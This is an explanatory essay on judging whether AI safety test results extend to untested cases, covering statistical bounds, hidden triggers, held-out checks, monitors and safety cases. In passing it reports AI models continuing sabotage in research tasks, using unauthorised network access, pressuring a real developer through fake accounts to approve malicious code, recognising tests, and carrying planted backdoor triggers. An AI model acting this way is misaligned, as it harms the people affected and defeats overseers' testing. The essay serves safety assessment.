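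Before release, an assessor can ask who would gain from a failure and how many attempts they could make. After release, the logs may contain long runs of nearly identical requests from one user, or an odd wording that spreads from one account to many. Either pattern is a sign that users are no longer reaching untested cases by chance.

Testers can respond by searching for the worst cases themselves. The developer can work on any failure they find, but finding none proves little, as in the search for simulated crashes. If 10,000 random attempts all fail to produce a harmful answer, the zero-failure bound for attempts of that kind is 0.03%, so up to 300,000 of a billion possible prompts could still produce one. A search that adapts to each reply is better than random attempts at finding dangerous prompts, but the bound doesn't apply to it, and attackers may have more time or better methods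 than the testers had.

The tested model could itself select where it fails. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that a sophisticated model might commit sabotage only when it is confident of success, and that AISI's tests might not catch this. Such a model would pass wherever testers were likely to notice a failure. AISI says a key next step is to develop methods that search for failures while keeping the scenarios realistic, since a model may easily recognise an artificial worst case as a test.

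### When the cause lies outside the compared text

Comparing two requests can reveal only causes of failure that are present in them. A hidden trigger is a feature that switches a model's behaviour and that testers do not know to vary. Somebody who tampered with the training data might plant one. If the trigger were a string of eight random letters, testers would have 26⁸, or about 209 billion, strings to try. Every safe prompt in the test would then have an unsafe version that differed only by those eight letters.

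Kutasov and colleagues document a milder case that nobody deliberately created. In a test that gave Claude Sonnet 4 an opportunity to sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved significantly more often when the prompt gave it a name other than Claude. The researchers suspect that a different name weakens the link to the character that safety training had shaped, so the model falls back on how AIs behave in stories. A company that sells an assistant under its own brand name makes the same kind of change, so it should test the assistant under that name.

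In a long task, the model's earlier steps become part of its input, so the instruction may match a tested one exactly while hundreds of pages of earlier work differ. AISI tested the effect of earlier steps by giving models research tasks in which sabotage had already begun. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% of the time, Opus 4.6 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never. AISI advises caution about these results because models increasingly recognise tests and the scenarios cover only some kinds of misbehaviour.

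A new tool can change the effect of the same instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In a closed simulation, the same attacks would have harmed nobody. Comparing prompts would not have revealed this difference, because it was in the network settings.

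In another case, the testers deliberately turned on the internet connection. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to find out what they can do. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one incident it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), says that the attempts failed and that the institute knows of no real-world harm. The count does not measure how much internet access changed the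 model's choices, but without that access its actions could not have reached real people or organisations.

Giving a model tools may also put it in situations its safety training didn't cover. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of Anthropic's training against harmful behaviour consisted of chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this was enough for models used mostly for chat, but not for models that act through tools. When they added descriptions of tools to the training chats, scores on the dilemma tests improved faster, even though the tools were no use for the requests.

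An assessor should therefore compare whole configurations, including the system prompt, history, tools and permissions, and treat a change in any of them as a new case. The most convincing test runs the complete system on tasks of realistic length. Such runs are expensive, so there will be few of them, and even 43 runs without a failure would leave an upper bound of 6.7% on the failure rate. They will also miss any trigger nobody thought to include. A realistic test can do real damage, which is one reason to monitor it closely. AISI no longer enables internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

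Repeating a test that went wrong does not settle whether newer models will behave better in real use. XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The better results would be a reason to expect better behaviour in real use if they came from improved training, but not if the newer models had merely recognised the test.

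## Deciding, checking the decision and keeping it current

After estimating the risk of an untested case and looking for reasons to distrust the estimate, an assessor can extend the verdict, extend it with monitoring and limits on use, or test the case first. The choice depends on how well the four premises hold and how bad a mistake would be.

### Three possible decisions

| Premise | Extend | Extend with limits and monitoring | Test first |
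|---|---|---|---|
| The verdicts on tested cases are right | People have checked a sample of the labels, including "safe" ones | People have checked a sample of the labels, including "safe" ones | Nobody has checked the labels |
| The case is close to tested ones | It matches them on every feature known to matter | It differs in one feature, which experts have reason to think harmless | It lies outside the tested range |
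| Verdicts change little over that distance | Tests of this system support this | The evidence is a small test or a similar system | Nobody knows, or tests found flips |
| Nothing selects the case for failure | It comes from ordinary users, and the tests were fresh | There is some doubt, which limits on use can reduce | Someone is looking for failures, or the developer trained on the tests |

One entry from the last column is enough to require testing, because a strong premise can't make up for a missing one. Monitoring can make up for some doubt about how quickly verdicts change, since failures may show up in the logs and the company can then withdraw the feature. If the judge is unreliable, though, monitoring isn't enough, because the judge will miss the same kinds of harmful answer in the logs as it did in the test.

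The more severe the harm, the lower the failure rate must be. Suppose the company will tolerate minor mistakes in 1% of answers, mistakes that could put somebody in hospital in 0.01%, and fatal mistakes in 0.0001%. The zero-failure bound then requires about 300, 30,000 and 3 million safe answers respectively. Pharmacists can't check 3 million answers, so for fatal mistakes the company needs a barrier, such as a program that blocks dangerous doses. Monitoring is also less useful for severe harm, because the company would find a fatal answer in the logs only after someone had received it.

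The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced AI models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. It requires a safety margin in any decision that a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for factors such as later gains in capability, users who get around the safeguards, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. The chapter sets no figure, but a developer could derive one from the errors in its own past estimates. If those estimates were sometimes three times too low, it could require new ones to be below a third of the acceptable rate.

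### The decisions for the medication assistant

The company can cover parents' questions that ask about a tested drug class in new words once it has run a rewording test. The test could use ten rewordings of each of 60 questions, including some with real users' misspellings. Rewordings of the same question are not independent, so this counts as 60 trials. If none flip, the upper bound on the share of questions that would flip is 4.9%. That may be enough for minor mistakes but not for dangerous ones.

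A teacher asks the assistant about a pupil's medicine, but none of the testers were teachers. Pharmacists may expect the right answer to be the same for a teacher as for a parent, but nobody has checked that the assistant answers both the same way. The company could let the assistant answer teachers' questions about storage and timing, send their questions about doses to a pharmacist, and have staff read a sample of the conversations.

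The company should test a thirteenth drug class before the assistant answers questions about it, because the results from the 12 tested classes still leave an upper bound of 22% on the chance that a new class fails. Until then, the assistant can refer those questions to a pharmacist.

The inference does not cover users who want harmful advice, even if each of their questions looks ordinary. The company needs a separate safety argument for these users, based on adversarial tests, limits on repeated attempts and barriers that work regardless of wording.

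### Hiding part of the tested set

An assessor can test the extrapolation itself in three steps:

1. Hide the verdicts on part of the tested set.
2. Use the remaining verdicts to predict the chance that each hidden case fails, and write the predictions down.
3. Reveal the hidden verdicts and score the predictions.

The hidden part should differ from the rest in the same way as the untested cases do. For example, the assessor should hide a whole drug class to learn about new classes, or all the long conversations to learn about long ones. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes three kinds of held-out test for methods that correct a model's misbehaviour: new scenarios from the same benchmark, a dataset from another domain, and a different task format. The failures in the held-out test must have the same cause as the original ones, because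 one kind of misbehaviour can have several causes and a method that fixes one may not fix another.

A common way to score predictions is the Brier score, where lower is better:

Brier score = average of (predicted chance of failure − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of failure and the outcome, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Lower scores are better, and predicting 50% every time gives 0.25. If 0.5% of cases fail, someone who predicts 0.5% for every case scores about 0.005, which looks excellent even though they have no idea which cases will fail. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), on predicting how models will misbehave after further training, therefore includes a baseline that always predicts the average rate for each type of misbehaviour. A similarity measure is useful only if its predictions beat such a baseline.

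This check doesn't work for the medication test, because all 600 answers were safe. The prediction "safe" will be right whichever class the assessor hides. A measure that grouped drugs by the first letter of their names would score as well as one based on pharmacology.

One way round this is to use graded scores. Pharmacists could rate each answer from 0 to 10, and the assessor could try to predict the ratings for a hidden class. The ratings would have to reflect danger, though, since an answer can be clear and thorough but still give the wrong dose.

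The other way is to use a system with known failures, such as an earlier version or one that researchers have deliberately made unsafe. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares models trained on bad medical advice with models trained on good medical advice. Across 11 comparisons, their rates of unsafe answers differed by 46 to 98 percentage points on medical questions and by 34 to 96 points on questions about do-it-yourself jobs, which the training had not covered. In these models, unsafe advice on one subject was a strong sign of unsafe advice on the other. But training on bad advice may change a model's behaviour broadly, whereas a carefully trained assistant may fail because it lacks one fact about one drug, and that kind of failure need not spread in the same way.

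### Predictions by developers and by stored answers

Chan proposes a formal test of such predictions, called a prediction evaluation. In one version, a developer submits a model and its test results to a regulator, who prepares a more varied set of tests of the same kind. The developer sees a detailed description of the new tests but can't run them, and predicts whether the model will succeed at each. If the predictions are little better than chance, the regulator could ask for more testing, require closer monitoring or block the release.

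The regulator needs a standard for good predictions. Chan suggests comparing the developer's predictions with those of a control group who know only basic facts, such as the model's size. Overestimating safety is usually the more dangerous error, but if the regulator punishes only that error, developers will learn to predict failure everywhere. To prevent this, Chan suggests also judging the reasoning behind the predictions.

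Chan also raises the objection that running the additional tests may be simpler. This is often true for a chatbot. Prediction evaluations are more useful where tests can't cover all the conditions of use, because they show how far to trust the developer's judgement about the untested conditions. They don't prove that this judgement will be reliable in conditions unlike any in the regulator's tests.

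Stored answers can also supply the predictions. In a project described on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Ho asked language models whether they would say statements such as "It's important to be kind to others". Ho then predicted each answer from the model's answers to the most similar statements, as measured by embeddings. The predictions correlated strongly with the actual answers for a wide range of models.

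To see how much this depended on near-duplicates, Ho excluded neighbours above a similarity limit. With a limit of 0.9, correlations that had been above 0.85 fell by only about 0.02, and those below 0.7 fell by about 0.10. With a limit of 0.8, they fell by about 0.20. Predictions from similar statements were still better than those from other models' answers for all but one model.

Ho then put the words "Hitler mode:" before each question. The average similarity to the nearest stored question fell from about 0.9 to 0.7, and for most models the stored answers became poor predictors. Some correlations were negative. Predictions improved again when Ho used stored answers to questions with the same prefix.

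This is encouraging evidence for predicting from neighbours where coverage is dense, but the conditions were favourable. Each dataset restated one attitude many times, so most statements had a close neighbour with much the same meaning. The models were also small or are now old.

### Monitoring for unfamiliar questions

The drop in similarity in Ho's experiment suggests a simple monitor. The company stores the embeddings of its tested questions and flags any new question whose similarity to the nearest tested one is below a threshold. The assistant can then hand the question to a pharmacist, and the testers can add it to the next test.

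Such a monitor detects unfamiliar questions, which are not always the ones the AI answers wrongly. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) simulated a perfect detector for image classifiers, which rejected every image from outside the original dataset and accepted every image from inside it. When the outside images showed kinds of object the classifier had never learned, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the outside images were blurred, brightened or altered by an attacker. It also rejected many altered images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

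The share of errors that such a detector misses depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose 2% of questions to the medication assistant are unfamiliar, and the assistant gives harmful answers to 5% of those and 0.5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 questions, 100 unfamiliar and 490 familiar ones get harmful answers. A perfect detector of unfamiliar questions would catch only 17% of the harmful answers, even though unfamiliar questions are ten times as likely to get one.

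An embedding-based monitor would do worse, because it may treat a question about taking methotrexate daily as familiar if the testers asked about taking it weekly. Staff therefore also need to read a random sample of answers to familiar questions. If the assistant answers 10,000 questions a day and pharmacists read 100 of the answers, their sample would include a harmful answer about every two days at a failure rate of 0.5%, and about every 100 days at 0.01%. The European Commission's examples of monitoring also include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and rewards for people who find flaws, which may reveal rare failures sooner.

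### Carrying a verdict to the next version

After an update, the system is no longer the one that was tested. The simplest response is to rerun the whole test, which is easy with 600 questions. Carrying the old verdict over is more tempting when testing takes experts' time or when a company runs many versions.

An appendix to the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the EU code mentioned above, allows this under strict conditions. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an already assessed one if it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. It must have no known differences, for example in architecture or safeguards, that would make the harm materially more likely.

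The rule about scores makes sense for dangerous capabilities, since a model that is no better at designing weapons gives an attacker no more help. It would be wrong for the medication assistant, because a version that knows less about drugs may make more mistakes. For that assistant, the assessor should require the new version to do at least as well as the old one.

A short test can show whether a version needs closer attention. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, studied 79 models with known results on 2,622 prompts, nearly all of them attacks. They gave each model a small sample of the prompts, embedded its responses and placed models with similar responses close together. To predict how often attacks would succeed on a model, they combined its own results on the sample with the results for its neighbours.

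The method picked out the most vulnerable quarter of models with a precision-recall score of 0.94 using 50 prompts, 98% fewer than in the full test, and 0.84 using ten. The score is high when the method finds most of the vulnerable models and raises few false alarms. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.25.

Most of this accuracy came from testing the new model rather than from its resemblance to others. Adding the neighbours' results to the model's own reduced the average error in the predicted success rate by about 5 percentage points with five prompts, but by only 0.2 points with 50. The study therefore gives more support for briefly testing each new version than for carrying over a verdict without a test.

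The method also ranks models without showing that any of them is safe. If attacks succeed 1% of the time, a sample of 50 attacks has a 60% chance of containing no successful ones. The main results come from a judge that counted almost any response without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack.

Even a change to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) can invalidate a verdict. Helm and colleagues ran the small model Gemma 3 4B with 100 different system prompts, and attack success rates ranged from 22% to 80%. Using 50 prompts from the attack set, their method identified the most vulnerable quarter of these set-ups with a score of 0.86.

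A company can reasonably apply its conclusion about a model's average failure rate to a new version if a short test on the same questions shows no meaningful difference and the tools, instructions and users are unchanged. If the conclusion is about rare or severe harm, the company should repeat the full test.

### What a short test inherits from the long one

Testers can make a short test more informative by choosing its prompts with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It models the chance that an AI model responds safely to a prompt as

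P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's general tendency to respond safely, b is the difficulty of the prompt, and a is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The most informative prompts have a high a and a difficulty close to the model's θ, where a safe response is about as likely as an unsafe one. A prompt that nearly every model passes provides little information about any of them. An adaptive test updates its estimate of θ after each response and uses it to pick the next prompt.

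*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study involving AISI, applied item response theory to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. For three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen prompts estimated the full score with 18 to 34% less error than ten random ones, while using 97 to 99% fewer prompts than the full benchmark. The advantage shrank in longer tests, and with 50 prompts, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

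A short test can estimate the full test's score well and still be too rough to support a safety claim. A fixed 25-prompt test of how strictly models refuse had a typical error of 4.7 percentage points on models left out of the fitting. That is accurate enough to detect a large change between versions, but not to show that fewer than 0.5% of answers are harmful.

The method can also separate models with nearly perfect scores. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) looked at a benchmark of 1,000 prompts on which 67 of 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time. Their estimates of θ for these models ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. But raw scores can already separate such models, since a score of 0.957 means 43 failures and a score of 0.999 means one. If a model has no failures, the data put no upper limit on θ, and the estimate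 depends on the statistician's starting assumptions.

A short test inherits the long test's range of prompts, its judge's mistakes and any leak of its prompts into training data. If models recognise the long test as a test, they may recognise the short one too. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that reproducing a benchmark's results with fewer prompts doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in use, or that the same prompts will remain informative for future models. They also found almost no correlation between strictness in refusing and truthfulness, so a short test of one trait can't replace a test of another.

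A shortened test can miss new failures. The researchers dropped prompts on which every model had the same result, because these can't distinguish between models. If a new version becomes the first to fail on one of those prompts, the short test won't reveal it. They also chose the left-out models at random, so many had close relatives among the models used for fitting. *Alignment Forecasting* uses a stricter design. It fits predictions on 12 weaker models and tests them on the five strongest, with new training datasets as well.

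Suppliers sometimes change a model without telling their customers. To detect this, a company can keep the responses from its original test and compare them with new ones. It first has to measure how much the responses normally vary, because a service doesn't exactly reproduce its own responses. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected 500 new responses from each of 16 online services and, by matching them to stored responses, correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models.

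### What to write down

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Barnett and Thiergart want outside experts to review the assumptions in such arguments, and want regulators to be able to stop development if the developer can't justify them. For reviewers to challenge an extended verdict, the safety case should record:

1. The claim: which harm it concerns, which cases it covers, and whether it limits the average risk or the risk in every case.
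2. The tested set: how the testers chose it, how often they ran each case, and the exact model, settings, instructions and tools.
3. The judge: its error rates on answers that people checked, and how many of the checked answers it had labelled safe.
4. The similarity measure: why the assessor chose those features, which other measures they tried, and the closest tested cases that failed.
5. The evidence that verdicts change little between neighbours, including predictions that turned out wrong.
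6. Reasons to suspect selection, such as training data that resemble the tests, signs that the model recognises them, or people who would gain from a failure.
7. The estimated risk, the method behind it and the safety margin.
8. The conditions that would end the extension, and who must act when one occurs.

The reader also needs to see some of the raw inputs and outputs. The European Commission requires at least five random examples from each relevant evaluation, and more if its AI Office asks. Five examples are enough to show what a test looked like, but a reader would need hundreds to check the judge.

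The chapter also requires developers to state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. They must update their report if one of those conditions occurs, after a serious incident, or after a material change in how people use the model. If a deliberate change to the model undermines the justification, developers must finish a new assessment before releasing the change.

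For the medication assistant, the conditions might be a harmful answer in the pharmacists' sample, a new version from the supplier, or a week in which more than 1% of questions are about untested drugs. The company should decide in advance what it will switch off in each case. When an assessed model loses its status as a safe reference, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* gives the developer six months to find another reference or bring the dependent model under the full requirements. At 10,000 questions a day, the assistant would answer about 1.8 million in that time.
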